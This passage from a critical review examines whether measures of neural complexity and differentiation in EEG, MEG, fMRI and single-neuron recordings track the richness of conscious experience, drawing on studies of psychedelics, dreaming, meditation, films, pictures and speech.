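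On placebo, complexity was lowest with the eyes closed and highest during the film. LSD raised it in all four conditions. In the statistical model, the drug added 0.047 with the eyes closed and 0.031 with the eyes open, about a third less. Mediano and colleagues describe this as competition between imagery that the drug produces and input from outside. Alpha power showed the same pattern, so another possible explanation is that opening the eyes had already suppressed much of the alpha rhythm, leaving less for LSD to remove.

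Complexity was highest when people watched the film on LSD, but none of their ratings of the experience peaked in that condition. With the eyes closed, people whose complexity rose more in certain brain regions reported more imagery, better mood or a greater loss of the sense of self. During the film, no correlation between complexity and the ratings exceeded 0.1. A complex signal may therefore reflect a complex stimulus as much as a rich experience.

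Across the four conditions, however, changes in complexity predicted every rating in at least one of the six brain regions examined, whereas changes in alpha power predicted only two ratings. Complexity may be most closely related to sensory experience. In auditory areas, for example, ratings of lost selfhood no longer helped to predict complexity once the model included ratings of complex imagery.

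A much larger experiment also found that context matters. Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, studied 62 adults who had never taken a psychedelic. They recorded EEG and fMRI during rest, meditation, music and a film, before and after 19 milligrams of psilocybin. The change in EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity was similar in the three eyes-closed conditions and lower during the film.

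The fMRI results are evidence against the idea that psychedelics mainly make brain activity more disordered. The researchers used machine learning to reduce each person's brain activity to a path through an abstract three-dimensional space. A second program then predicted from each point on the path which of the four conditions the person was in. Its predictions were more accurate for people who reported stronger mystical-type experiences (r = 0.64). If psilocybin had only added noise, the conditions should have become harder to tell apart. Since the conditions came in a fixed order, gradual changes in the drug's effects may have made the predictions more accurate, although Stoliker and colleagues point out that activity was already distinctive during the first condition.

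These results are compatible with higher EEG diversity, because the two methods cover different timescales. Activity can become less predictable over fractions of a second while following a more distinctive course over minutes. But the results suggest that Lempel-Ziv complexity misses some of the organisation that accompanies a profound experience.

### Waking people from dreams

Dreams can be vivid even when the sleeper's EEG is less diverse than in waking, so diversity cannot measure richness on a single scale across all states. Within one stage of sleep, however, dreaming could still go with higher diversity than not dreaming.

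Aamodt and colleagues tested this in two studies by repeatedly waking volunteers and immediately asking whether they had been dreaming. Complexity varied with sleep stage, but within N2 sleep it did not differ significantly between awakenings with and without a dream report. In the first study, complexity over the back of the head was higher when people described their dreams as more like perceiving than thinking. The second study also asked how vivid and how diverse the dreams were, which is unusually close to asking about phenomenological differentiation. It found no significant relationship between complexity and any of these ratings, and it did not replicate the first study's result.

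Forgetting could hide a real difference, and it is hard to know which stretch of sleep a report describes. But these problems affect every dream study, and the pooled dream database and the TMS experiment on NREM sleepers still showed differences within a single stage of sleep. So brain activity contains some information about dreaming, but Lempel-Ziv complexity seems to capture little of it.

### Meditation that empties experience

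Some forms of meditation aim to reduce the content of experience while the person stays alert. In jhāna, a Buddhist practice, meditators concentrate on a mental image of the breath until sights, sounds and bodily sensations fade. If neural diversity followed the richness of experience, diversity should fall during jhāna.

Mago, Brahinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality*, found the reverse in ten meditators with an average of 8,820 hours of experience. They recorded the meditators' EEG on four days of a silent retreat, during both jhāna and ordinary mindfulness of breathing. The meditators reported more sensory fading during jhāna than during mindfulness (p = 0.014), but their Lempel-Ziv complexity was higher (p = 0.004), significantly so at 28 of 32 electrodes. Three other measures of irregularity were also higher.

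Mago and colleagues had preregistered a prediction of this increase. They think jhāna brings the brain closer to criticality, a balance between order and chaos in which it can enter many states without becoming unstable. A separate measure of chaotic behaviour fell during jhāna, which fits this view and suggests that the extra diversity was not just noise. If they are right, diversity would reflect how flexible the brain is, which could be high even when a person is experiencing little.

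The EEG also showed less alpha and more gamma activity during jhāna. Less alpha could raise complexity, as it may under psychedelics, and some of the gamma could come from muscles. Fading sensations might also give way to subtle experiences that a rating of sensory fading would not capture. Earlier studies of meditation found both higher and lower complexity, perhaps partly because they compared different practices with different control conditions. The finding therefore needs to be repeated in more than ten experts, ideally with a direct measure of how varied their experience was.

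## Do meaningful images and films evoke more differentiated activity?

Researchers can test whether differentiation follows the content of experience by keeping people awake and changing only what they see. In three small studies co-written by Giulio Tononi, films and photographs evoked more differentiated brain activity than visual noise. This supports a link between differentiation and content, but a film differs from noise in many ways besides being less monotonous.

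### A Chaplin film and its scrambled versions

Boly and colleagues showed six people a four-minute clip from Charlie Chaplin's silent film *City Lights*, along with two altered versions. For one, they cut the clip into four-second pieces and shuffled them. For the other, they moved the pixels of every frame to random positions, which produced television noise with the same mix of light and dark as the film. Each person watched each version 30 times, which took about seven hours of scanning in total.

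The analysis resembled the one for PCI, with repeated viewings of a film in place of repeated magnetic pulses. For each of about 200 moments in the clip, the researchers compared the activity of each voxel (a small block of brain tissue) in all 30 viewings with its activity during a black screen. The voxel got a 1 for that moment if the difference was statistically significant, and a 0 otherwise. They then computed the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting matrix, which had about 94,000 rows, one per voxel.

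A second analysis compared a voxel's activity at each moment with its average over the clip. A voxel that is equally active throughout gets only 1s in the first analysis and only 0s in the second, so the second is a purer measure of change over time. The last two rows of the table give averages over the six people, with each person's scores scaled so that the highest is 1.

| | Film | Scrambled film | Noise |
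|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the images themselves | 1,356 | 1,773 | 2,976 |
| Voxels more active than during a black screen | 907 | 947 | 104 |
| Complexity of brain activity, compared with a black screen | 0.995 | 0.819 | 0.593 |
| Complexity of brain activity, compared with the clip's average | 1 | 0.474 | 0.051 |

The complexity of brain activity was highest for the film and lowest for noise, the reverse of the order for the images' own complexity. In the first analysis, one person had a slightly higher score for the scrambled film (7,729) than for the original (7,492). In the second, all six people showed the predicted order, which would happen by chance about once in 47,000 times.

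The scores are useful only for comparing conditions within one person. In the first analysis, the same film gave one viewer a score of 16,368 and another a score of 1,399, but the first viewer's experience was surely not 12 times as varied. The paper also lists separate scores for increases and decreases in activity. The scores for decreases are almost identical in the two analyses, apparently because of a copying error, so they are best ignored.

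### More patterns, or just more activity?

The noise activated far fewer voxels than the film did, and a matrix with few 1s contains few patterns however the 1s are arranged. In Boly and colleagues' example participant, about 7,000 of the 94,000 voxels ever became significantly active during the film, so at most about 7% of the entries were 1s. In this range, raising the share of 1s in a random matrix from 2% to 4% increases the expected number of patterns by about 70%. The average gap in complexity between film and noise in the first analysis was also about 70%, so a difference in the amount of activity could have produced all of it.

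The formula for PCI corrects for the proportion of 1s, but Boly and colleagues left this correction out. They argue that they did not need it, because the viewers were equally conscious throughout and the three versions had a similar average intensity. They also wanted to know the absolute number of patterns. They acknowledge that counting the active voxels could also have distinguished the three conditions, but they prefer Lempel-Ziv complexity because a count would fail in other experiments. For example, a picture that alternated with a black screen would activate many voxels but produce only two patterns. That is a good reason to prefer complexity in general, but it doesn't show that complexity added anything in this case, and the paper has no control that separates the number of patterns from the amount of activity.

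Comparing the original film with the scrambled one avoids part of this problem. The two activated similar numbers of voxels, and no voxel's average activity differed significantly between them, yet the scrambled film usually produced lower complexity. But two films can produce the same average activity while one produces larger swings around it. The fMRI signal takes several seconds to build up, so an area that responds to faces can reach a strong signal if a face stays on the screen for 12 seconds. If scrambling splits that shot into three separate pieces, the same area may produce three weaker peaks, some of them below the threshold for being coded as a 1. This delay could therefore explain some of the difference in complexity between the two films, whatever the viewers experienced.

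Varied activity could also come from regions that do not affect one another, like the photodiodes in a camera. Boly and colleagues therefore estimated integration with a measure called Φ*, which compares how much information the present activity of 80 brain regions carries about their earlier activity when the regions are treated as one system and when they are treated as two separate halves. Φ* was highest for the film and lowest for noise, but the averages differed by only a few per cent (0.999, 0.977 and 0.959 for one set of regions). The researchers tried 1,000 of the roughly 5 × 10^22 ways to halve 80 regions, and they call such estimates "extremely undersampled approximations". When two regions respond to the same film, activity in one can also predict activity in the other without any signals passing between them, so these results are weak evidence of integration.

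### Differentiation as distance

Few people would agree to watch a film 30 times, and Lempel-Ziv complexity is calculated only from whether a response crosses a threshold. Mensen and colleagues developed another method, differentiation analysis, which measures how far apart the responses to different stimuli are. It treats the brain's response to a picture as a point, with one coordinate for the voltage at each channel at each moment. They recorded 257 channels and used the first 800 milliseconds after each picture appeared, so each point has more than 50,000 coordinates.

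The distance between two responses a and b is the ordinary Euclidean distance:

d(a, b) = √[Σ (a_k − b_k)²]

where a_k and b_k are the voltages at coordinate k. With only two coordinates, a response of 2 and 4 microvolts and a response of 5 and 8 microvolts are √(3² + 4²) = 5 microvolts apart. The differentiation of a category of pictures, such as animals, is the mean distance between the responses to pictures in that category. The category differentiation index (CDI) then compares natural pictures with artificial ones:

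CDI = (D_natural − D_artificial) / D_between

Here D_natural and D_artificial are the average differentiation of the natural and artificial categories, and D_between is the mean distance between responses to pictures from different categories. The CDI is positive if responses to natural pictures differ more from one another than responses to artificial pictures do.

Mensen and colleagues tested nine men aged 24 to 29 with 340 images, 34 in each of ten categories. Seven categories were natural: animals, buildings, cars, food, household objects, people and sports. The other three were coloured pixel noise, overlapping disks, and phase-scrambled photographs, which look like blurry clouds. The disk images had edges and other spatial statistics in the same range as those of natural photographs. Each picture stayed on the screen for one second while the participant looked at its centre.

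Differentiation was higher for the natural categories in the group as a whole (p = 0.001). Six of the nine men showed a significant difference individually, and two others came close. The researchers tested significance by shuffling the picture labels 5,000 times and checking how often the shuffled data gave an equally extreme CDI.

The effect was strongest at electrodes over the center and back of the head, which is plausible for visual stimuli. Mensen and colleagues also analyzed only 20 of these electrodes, which they had chosen because the effect was strong there in the same nine men. All nine showed the effect in this analysis, but choosing the electrodes this way makes the result weaker evidence than it seems.

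They also repeated the analysis in steps of 20 milliseconds to see when the responses diverged. The divergence peaked about 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and again for longer, from about 300 to 500 milliseconds. They suggest that the first peak might reflect the experience itself and the second the viewer attending to it and reflecting on it. This interpretation is speculative. The evidence for the early peak is also modest, because it was significant only at the selected electrodes (p = 0.039), whereas the later peak was also significant when the analysis included every electrode.

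With nine participants, the experiment could not show which individual categories differed. There are 45 pairs of categories, so a difference between any one pair needs a p-value of about 0.001 to count as significant. The test the researchers used allows only 512 permutations with nine people, so the lowest possible p-value was about 0.002.

### Larger responses are further apart

Euclidean distance depends on the strength of a response as well as its pattern. If every voltage in the small example doubles, the responses become (4, 8) and (10, 16), and the distance between them rises from 5 to 10 microvolts, although neither response has changed shape. A category that evokes stronger responses can therefore appear more differentiated even if its responses are no more varied in shape. Dividing by D_between doesn't correct this, because the same divisor applies to both kinds of picture.

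Mensen and colleagues considered correlation distance, which ignores overall strength, but chose Euclidean distance. Every picture evokes much the same sequence of waves, and differences between pictures are likely to be small changes in the size or location of those waves, which correlation distance would partly discard. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the later peak ambiguous. From about 200 milliseconds onwards, natural pictures evoked stronger average responses than artificial ones, so some of the greater distance may come from greater strength.

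At the early peak, the average responses to natural and artificial pictures did not differ significantly. This is better evidence that the patterns themselves were more varied, although a study of nine people could miss a modest difference in response strength.

Background activity also adds to the distances. If r_a and r_b are the true responses to two pictures, and each recording includes unrelated noise with a total variance of V, then on average

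d² = |r_a − r_b|² + 2V

Even two responses to the same picture will be some distance apart. Mensen and colleagues recognise that single EEG responses are noisy and use the artificial pictures as a baseline. This works if V is the same for both kinds of picture, but it might not be if people blink more, tense their muscles or let their attention drift when the pictures are dull. The researchers removed blinks and muscle activity as far as they could. Comparing responses to repeated presentations of one picture would test this directly, and the experiment included 20 pictures that each appeared four times.

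### Novelty, prediction and what viewers said

The researchers used those 20 pictures to test whether familiarity affects differentiation, since familiar pictures might evoke weaker or more uniform responses than new ones. Each participant had already seen them at least 15 times while the researchers fitted the electrodes. Differentiation was about the same for familiar and new pictures (p = 0.44). It was also unrelated to how familiar participants said the subject of a picture was.

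Predictability did affect differentiation. Before each picture, participants saw a question mark, the name of the category or an outline of the picture. Differentiation was lowest after an outline (p = 0.041). This effect appeared mainly towards the front of the head, away from the selected electrodes, so it doesn't explain the difference between natural and artificial pictures. But it complicates the claim that differentiation follows experience, because seeing an outline first presumably doesn't make pictures harder to tell apart.

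After the experiment, participants rated how distinct the images in each category were. They gave one rating for simple features, such as hair colour, and another for higher-level features, such as age. Both ratings predicted differentiation, and the higher-level rating still did when the researchers controlled for the simple-feature rating. The higher-level rating correlated significantly with differentiation in seven of the nine men, and the simple-feature rating did in three.

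Differences between the images in brightness, contrast and spatial structure also predicted neural differentiation, but pixel-by-pixel correlations did not. When Mensen and colleagues removed the effect of contrast and spatial structure, image category (natural or artificial) still predicted differentiation (p = 0.002), as did the participants' ratings (p = 0.001).

These ratings are the strongest part of the study because they test whether differentiation is linked to what people perceive. But each person rated only ten categories. If the natural categories score high on both ratings and differentiation, and the artificial ones score low on both, the two measures will correlate even if they are unrelated among the seven natural categories. A stricter test would measure the correlation within the natural pictures alone.

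### Video clips

In 2018, Mensen, Marshall, Sasai and Tononi adapted differentiation analysis to continuous EEG recorded while people watched video clips. *Detecting differences in conscious contents using EEG complexity measures*, a plan for a later experiment, summarizes their study. The eight participants watched eight kinds of clip: familiar films, new films, films played backwards, films reduced to outlines, shuffled films, two kinds of phase-scrambled film, and television noise.

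Responses to a film have no single starting point, so the researchers could not line them up as they had with pictures. Instead, they measured the distances between the power spectra of the EEG at different times during a clip. A clip scores highly if the balance of slow and fast activity keeps changing. This method can score a single viewing, which would be very useful with patients or children. However, it can't separate activity that the film causes from other changes, which the fMRI study could do with its 30 viewings. For example, someone who keeps dozing off and waking up could score highly even while looking at a blank wall.

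Participants rated how interesting, meaningful and understandable the clips were, and how many different experiences they had while watching. The last question comes close to asking about phenomenological differentiation. According to Mayner and colleagues, human fMRI and EEG studies have shown that neural differentiation correlates with how rich or meaningful people find a stimulus. Gandhi and colleagues similarly write that it reflects people's reports of meaningfulness. These summaries fit the two EEG studies but not the fMRI study, in which Boly and colleagues treated the ranking of the three versions as obvious instead of basing it on viewers' ratings. The direct evidence for a link with ratings therefore comes from only 17 participants, or fewer if anyone took part in both EEG studies.

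It is also unclear which rating matters. A clip that people understand is usually more interesting than noise, and it probably gives them more distinct experiences. If all the ratings rise together, differentiation could reflect interest, and therefore attention, rather than the number of distinct experiences.

### What else does scrambling remove?

Scrambling the pixels of a film removes its edges, shapes and smooth motion along with its story. It also evens out brightness over larger areas. The average brightness of a patch of n randomly placed pixels varies only 1/√n as much as the brightness of a single pixel, or one hundredth as much for a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. Any detector that averages brightness over a wide area therefore responds almost identically from one noise frame to the next, even though nearly every pixel has changed.

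A camera with a blurred lens and a slow shutter would record more variety from a film than from noise, but this wouldn't be evidence that it had experiences. Similar blurring could occur in the fMRI study, because many visual neurons respond to fairly large areas and the scanner took only one image for every 33 frames of the film. Boly and colleagues showed that noise is more complex than the film pixel by pixel, but this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that blurring removes more of the variety from noise. A better control would measure the complexity of the stimuli after blurring them in space and time as the visual system and the scanner do. The EEG study of pictures came closer to this by controlling for contrast and spatial structure.

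This weakness affects a medical use that Mensen and colleagues propose. They write that if natural stimuli evoked much more differentiation than meaningless ones in a patient diagnosed as vegetative, this would strongly suggest that the patient was conscious. But everyone in the three studies was awake and conscious, so the results can't show that the difference disappears without consciousness. Visual areas can still distinguish some stimuli under light anaesthesia. Mayner and colleagues, for example, mapped the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised mice by recording its responses to stimuli in different parts of the visual field. Before using the method in patients, researchers would need to test it in people during dreamless sleep or deep anaesthesia.

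Eye movements might also explain the results of the fMRI study. Viewers tend to follow the characters in a film, often in much the same way each time, whereas noise gives them nothing to follow. Each movement shifts the image on the retina and activates the areas that control the eyes. If the movements happen at the same points in every viewing, repeating the film strengthens their effect on the results instead of removing it. Boly and colleagues tracked participants' eyes to check that they stayed alert but did not report the data. Eye movements are a smaller concern in the picture experiment, where participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen.

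Attention is harder to control. The thirty viewings of the noise lasted more than two hours in total, and it is very unlikely that anyone watched it as closely as the Chaplin film. People whose minds wander may have varied thoughts, but these come at different times in each viewing, so the statistical test treats them as random variation. The low score for television noise therefore shows that the noise drove little consistent variety in brain activity, not that the viewers' whole experience was monotonous. In the picture experiment, the natural categories also outnumbered the artificial ones by seven to three, which Mensen and colleagues acknowledge could have drawn more attention to the natural pictures.

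Scrambling a film in four-second pieces avoids many of these problems because it keeps every frame and nearly all the motion. But it can introduce as many as 63 abrupt cuts into a clip of this length, and the cuts themselves may affect brain activity. *Neural responses to shot changes by cut in cinematographic editing* used EEG to look for such effects.

It is also debatable whether a scrambled film gives people fewer distinct experiences. They still see almost all the same faces, places and movements, and mainly lose the plot, the build-up to the jokes and the ability to anticipate what comes next. Losing these could reduce the variety of their thoughts and feelings, but the unexpected jumps might make what they see feel more varied. Without ratings, the prediction that the scrambled film should fall in the middle is only an assumption. The evidence for it is also inconsistent, since Orłowski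 and Bola found no difference in EEG complexity between original and scrambled videos.

### What "meaningful" means here

Mensen and colleagues define a meaningful difference between images as any aspect that lets a viewer distinguish them in experience, and a set of images is more meaningful if it contains more such differences. Meaningfulness is therefore a property of a whole set for a particular viewer, whereas in ordinary language a picture is meaningful if it matters to someone or represents something. By their definition, a set of abstract paintings that represent nothing could be very meaningful, while nearly identical photographs of a dead parent would form an almost meaningless set, even though they might move someone deeply.

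The definition clarifies the hypothesis by connecting meaningfulness directly to phenomenological differentiation. It also changes what counts as a confound. Boly and colleagues argue that a change in neural differentiation reflects meaningfulness even when it is caused by low-level regularities, such as edges. Their argument is consistent with the definition if moving an edge makes an image look different, but only viewers' reports can show which differences they experience.

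By the strict definition, phase-scrambled pictures should fall somewhere between photographs and noise, but experiments can easily depart from this definition. Boly and colleagues decided against using them as a baseline because different scrambled frames look clearly different, even though none contains a recognisable object. Mensen and colleagues put them in the meaningless group, while acknowledging that viewers can tell them apart by simple features. Mayner and colleagues also describe their phase-scrambled films for mice as meaningless. Researchers who classify stimuli by whether they contain recognisable objects are partly testing the response to objects, which is narrower than the response to variety in experience.

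### One picture, two experiences

The cleanest way to remove the effect of the stimulus is to keep it the same while the experience changes. The experiment planned in *Detecting differences in conscious contents* would do this with blurred pictures of famous people and household objects. The researchers would adjust the blur so that viewers usually can't recognise a picture until they have seen a clear version, then compare EEG responses to the same blurred picture before and after recognition. The plan includes a similar test with distorted speech, which matters because earlier results for sound have sometimes been the opposite of those for vision. More than 30 participants would rate their experiences for diversity, unity, meaningfulness, intelligibility and vividness. Topor (2025), in *Can EEG complexity measures discriminate between visual- and auditory-evoked differences*, recommended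 the plan after review.

This design rules out differences in edges, brightness and blur, but recognition may still bring more attention, and the viewing with recognition always comes second. The planned analysis uses Lempel-Ziv complexity and a version of PCIst to measure how complex the response to each stimulus is, whereas Mensen and colleagues measured how far apart the responses to different stimuli were. As they point out, the responses could all be complex and still be nearly the same. Applying their distance measure to the blurred pictures would test the original claim more directly. If the claim is right, the responses should be further apart once viewers can recognise the people and objects in the same blurred pictures.

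## Does the relation hold for sound as well as sight?

The experiments with films and photographs tested only vision. When researchers altered videos and audiobooks in the same way, EEG was more diverse for meaningful video than for noise, but less diverse for meaningful speech than for noise. If neural differentiation follows the variety of experience in general, a story should raise it whether people watch it or listen to it.

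### Cartoons and audiobooks

Orłowski and Bola recorded EEG from 24 young adults while they watched silent clips of *Tom and Jerry* cartoons, listened to clips of a Polish audiobook, and rested while looking at a cross. Each clip lasted 30 seconds and came in an original, a scrambled or a noise version, made much as Boly and colleagues had altered the Chaplin film. The scrambled clips consisted of shuffled three-second fragments. For the noise version of the audiobook, the researchers randomly reordered the 44,100 samples in each second of sound, which turns speech into a steady hiss. The conditions came in random order, and nobody saw or heard the same clip twice.

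The researchers computed LZs (single channels) and LZc (all channels together) on ten-second segments. With LZs, the original cartoons scored higher than visual noise (p = 0.002), and the original audiobook scored lower than the hiss (p = 0.004). These differences look small (Cohen's d of 0.28 and −0.27), but the paper apparently divides them by the spread of scores between people. Dividing by the spread of the within-person differences, as the paper does for comparisons with rest, would give values between 0.7 and 0.8 in size. The scrambled versions did not differ significantly from the originals for either sight or sound, so the order of events in the story had no clear effect.

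The table compares each condition with rest. A positive d means diversity was higher than at rest, and the p-values in brackets are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Condition | LZs, d (p) | LZc, d (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon, original | 0.69 (0.012) | 0.24 (0.76) |
| Cartoon, scrambled | 0.38 (0.22) | 0.15 (0.92) |
| Visual noise | 0.19 (0.75) | 0.13 (0.92) |
| Audiobook, original | −0.84 (0.002) | −0.67 (0.015) |
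| Audiobook, scrambled | −1.03 (< 0.001) | −1.30 (< 0.001) |
| Hiss | −0.04 (0.87) | −0.54 (0.056) |

The opposite effects of meaning were much less clear with LZc. Video again scored higher than sound overall, but the test of whether meaning affected the two senses differently was not significant (p = 0.095). The data were about twice as likely if there was no such difference, which is too weak to settle the question. The difference appeared with LZc when the researchers repeated the analysis using other methods of removing artefacts. Their main finding therefore depends mostly on LZs, although speech lowers diversity below its resting level by both measures.

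Eye movements may explain part of the difference between sight and sound. Participants kept their eyes on a cross during the sounds and at rest, but could look around the screen during the cartoons.

### Faster, slower and backward speech

The same laboratory had already tested speech alone. In *Informativeness of Auditory Stimuli Does Not Affect EEG Signal Diversity*, Bola, Orłowski and colleagues (2018) played a crime novel to 19 people at five rates, from 65% to 135% of the original speed. The fastest version contained about twice as many words per minute as the slowest. The researchers expected this extra information to make experience more varied and the EEG more diverse.

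The speed of speech had no significant effect on LZs or LZc, and the data were four to seven times as likely if speed had no effect as if it had one. This is fairly good evidence that speed doesn't affect these measures. It is weaker evidence about experience because, as Bola and colleagues point out, people may take in less detail from each sentence when speech is faster.

Playing the novel backwards made it unintelligible but did not change diversity either. Backward speech keeps the pauses and most of the changes in loudness of ordinary speech, whereas the hiss in the later experiment has neither. If forward and backward speech score the same and a hiss scores higher, the low scores for speech are more likely due to its rhythm than its meaning.

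Orłowski and Bola suggest that because brain rhythms tend to follow the rhythm of speech, hearing speech could make activity across the cortex more synchronized and therefore less diverse. They expect this effect to be stronger for meaningful speech, but the result for backward speech does not support that part of the explanation. The hiss and the backward speech were used in different experiments, so comparing them directly in the same people would be a better test.

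### Is rest a neutral baseline?

In the 2018 experiment, LZs was higher at rest than while participants listened to normal speech (p = 0.002). Bola and colleagues suggest that a resting person's attention wanders between thoughts, bodily sensations and the surroundings, while a listener has one type of experience throughout, even though its details keep changing. If so, EEG diversity might reflect how many types of experience someone has. This remains a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants about their experiences.

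In all 19 people, LZc was lower in the last quarter of the session than in the first, probably because they were getting tired. The random order of conditions keeps this from biasing the comparison between speech and rest, but it would bias a study that always recorded rest first.

A much larger dataset shows that visual stimulation doesn't always raise diversity. *Fluctuations in Neural Complexity During Wakefulness Relate To Conscious Level and Cognition* (Mediano, Ikkala and colleagues, 2021) analysed MEG and fMRI recordings of healthy adults of all ages. In MEG, diversity was lower than at rest in every task that required a response, including naming pictures and reacting to visual signals. In fMRI, it was higher than at rest during both a film and the task with visual signals. The researchers could not explain this difference between MEG and fMRI. It remained when they scored the fMRI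 signals one at a time, as they had with MEG, so joining the signals into one string did not cause it.

In the MEG results, people reacted slightly faster when diversity had been higher in the preceding four seconds, by about 5 milliseconds for a rise of 0.01. Mediano, Ikkala and colleagues think that high diversity at rest may also indicate a state of readiness, in which the brain can switch quickly between many possibilities. A person waiting for something to happen could be in such a state without having an especially varied experience.

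Sound does not always lower diversity either. In the placebo sessions of the LSD experiment, Mediano and colleagues found that music or a film added 0.013 to MEG diversity, about half as much as opening the eyes. Orłowski and Bola cite a preprint of that study as evidence that listening lowers diversity, but the published version suggests the opposite. The music was ambient and instrumental, so it had no syllables for brain rhythms to follow and probably demanded less attention than a story. Either difference could explain why speech lowered diversity and music did not.

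### Can the hypothesis survive?

Orłowski and Bola conclude that the diversity of ongoing EEG is not a general index of how variable experience is, because such an index should respond to meaning in the same way across the senses. Their argument assumes that an audiobook gives people a more varied experience than a hiss. This is plausible, but they did not check it with ratings because, they explain, they knew of no suitable tool for measuring how much experience varies during a continuous recording.

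Diversity could still follow the variety of experience if close attention to one voice narrows experience while a hiss leaves the mind free to wander. But visual noise leaves the mind just as free, and it scored lower than the cartoons. This explanation therefore requires watching a cartoon to be a more varied experience than daydreaming, and listening to an audiobook to be a less varied one. It also has trouble with backward speech, which scored about the same as normal speech but can hardly absorb a listener as a story does. Researchers could test the explanation by interrupting people at random moments and asking what they had been experiencing.

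Differences between the senses could also explain why video scores higher than sound. Vision takes up more of the cortex than hearing does, and looking at something interesting suppresses the alpha rhythm, which tends to raise diversity. The size of the visual cortex can't explain why speech scores lower than rest, but alpha might, if listening closely strengthens it by making people disengage from what they see. In the 2018 experiment, the difference between rest and speech was largest over the parietal cortex, where alpha is usually strong. However, this explanation conflicts with much of the original claim, because diversity would then depend on how engaged the visual system is, not on how varied the whole experience is. The EEG data from the cartoon experiment are public, so researchers could check how much of the result remains after correcting for the spectrum.

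Scalp EEG may also pick up too little of the relevant activity, since much of the auditory cortex lies inside a deep fold. In both auditory experiments, the researchers measured voltages relative to electrodes at the ears, which can subtract some auditory activity from the other channels, according to *Detecting differences in conscious contents using EEG complexity measures*. Poor coverage could explain why varied sounds do not raise diversity, but it is a less convincing explanation for why speech lowers it.

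The reply with the clearest testable prediction is that ongoing EEG mixes the activity a stimulus evokes with much unrelated activity. Boly and colleagues measured the fMRI activity that recurred over 30 viewings of a film, and Mensen and colleagues aligned EEG responses to the moment each picture appeared, whereas the cartoon experiment played each piece once and scored all the activity together. Speech might evoke varied responses while making the rest of the EEG more regular, which would lower total diversity.

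If this is right, researchers who play the same recordings many times and keep only the neural activity that recurs should find more differentiated responses to speech than to a hiss. If they don't, the hypothesis will have failed for hearing under the kind of method that supported it for vision. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because speech also varies more than a hiss in loudness and pitch, so even a microphone would produce a more varied signal in response to speech.

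### The same sound before and after recognition

To avoid this problem, an experiment has to change what people experience without changing the sound. *Detecting differences in conscious contents* is a registered report, so reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. Besides blurred pictures, the plan uses noise-vocoded speech. A computer divides a recorded word into eight frequency bands, measures how the loudness of each band changes, and applies the same changes to white noise. The result sounds like a harsh whisper that keeps the word's rhythm but loses its fine detail. Listeners usually can't recognise the word until they have heard the clear recording.

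The distorted word is physically identical before and after recognition, so its rhythm can't explain a difference in the EEG. After recognition, the score should stay the same if the low diversity during audiobooks came only from the rhythm of speech, fall if understanding speech makes the brain's response less complex, and rise if complexity follows the number of distinctions people hear. In one of the planned ratings, participants report this number directly.

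The plan's 17 hypotheses each state that two conditions will differ, but not in which direction, because earlier results were inconsistent. A fall in complexity after recognition would therefore confirm one of the hypotheses but contradict the idea that complexity rises with the variety of experience. The ratings will matter most for deciding between these interpretations, but their analysis is only exploratory in the plan.

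The timing of the analysis could also hide an effect. The main analysis of sounds covers only the first 350 milliseconds. Many of the recordings are names of famous people, which usually take longer than that to say, so the analysis may end before a listener knows whose name it is. An additional analysis will cover activity up to 700 milliseconds. The researchers will score each presentation separately instead of averaging repeated ones, so much of the unrelated activity will remain in the signal.

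The sample will include between 25 and 51 people, depending on how soon the evidence becomes conclusive. The researchers calculated from earlier data that detecting an effect of meaning could take 79 people with Lempel-Ziv complexity, compared with 51 with the version of PCIst they plan to use. A null result would therefore be less informative for Lempel-Ziv complexity than for PCIst.

Topor gave the plan provisional acceptance in May 2025, while the researchers were waiting for ethics approval. They expected to need 8 to 11 months after full acceptance to collect the data and finish the paper. The review platform's page for the project lists no results, and neither does *Measuring conscious contents using EEG complexity*, an abstract that appears to describe the same experiment.

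### Imagined pictures

People who imagine a scene have some of the experience of seeing it without the visual input. If differentiation follows experience and not just sensory input, it should remain fairly high when people imagine a varied series of scenes, and it should be higher in people with richer imagery.

*Neural Complexity Signatures of Visual Mental Imagery*, a preprint by Gao and Diniz, compared imagining with seeing in 46 people. The researchers predicted that imagery would raise Lempel-Ziv complexity over the back of the head at 30 to 60 Hz, but found no rise. When they analysed frequencies from 1 to 200 Hz together, the distribution of complexity over the scalp differed between imagining and seeing (p = 0.005). This could reflect a change in which areas are active, but tense muscles also produce signals in much of that range. The researchers removed the components that a program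 classified as muscle activity, though some muscle activity may have remained.

In the preprint, Gao and Diniz also split participants into "high-decoding" and "low-decoding" groups according to the complexity of their EEG during imagery. They interpret the first group's more complex EEG as a sign of successful mental reconstruction, but the split guaranteed that difference, whatever the participants imagined. A fair test would group people by something independent of complexity, such as their ratings of how vivid and varied their images were.

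## Which neurons show differentiation that fits perception?

The human studies of films, pictures and sounds measured differentiation across large parts of the brain. But the argument for neural differentiation applies only to the neurons that support experience. The activity of other neurons may vary with the stimulus, the body's movements or arousal. Researchers have therefore recorded individual neurons in mice to find populations whose differentiation fits what the animal probably perceives. The two main studies found such populations, but in different layers of the cortex.

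### Why whole-brain signals cannot settle the question

EEG and fMRI combine the activity of many neurons. If a film makes activity more varied in the neurons that support vision and more uniform in their neighbours, the combined signal may hardly change. Neurons that contribute nothing to experience can also raise the differentiation score. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, mention binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and the viewer perceives only one at a time. The unperceived picture can still trigger activity throughout the visual system, and a score for the whole visual cortex would include that activity.

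The review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* similarly argues for recording single neurons in people. Such recordings can distinguish neurons that represent a percept from neighbours that prepare a movement or reflect arousal. They may also be the only way to detect a percept that depends on a small, specific group of cells.

### How spectral differentiation works

Both mouse studies used spectral differentiation, a measure first developed for the EEG of people watching video clips. Researchers cut the recording into short stretches of equal length, called states, and calculate the power spectrum of each neuron's activity in each state. For each state, they then join the spectra of all the neurons into one list of numbers. The distance between two states is the Euclidean distance between their lists, as in the picture experiment, and spectral differentiation is the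 median distance over all pairs of states.

Suppose two neurons each fire three times in three states, with four samples per state. A 1 marks a spike, and the spectrum gives the power at 0, 1 and 2 cycles per state.

| State | Regular neuron | Its spectrum | Irregular neuron | Its spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1, 1, 1 | 0000 | 0, 0, 0 |
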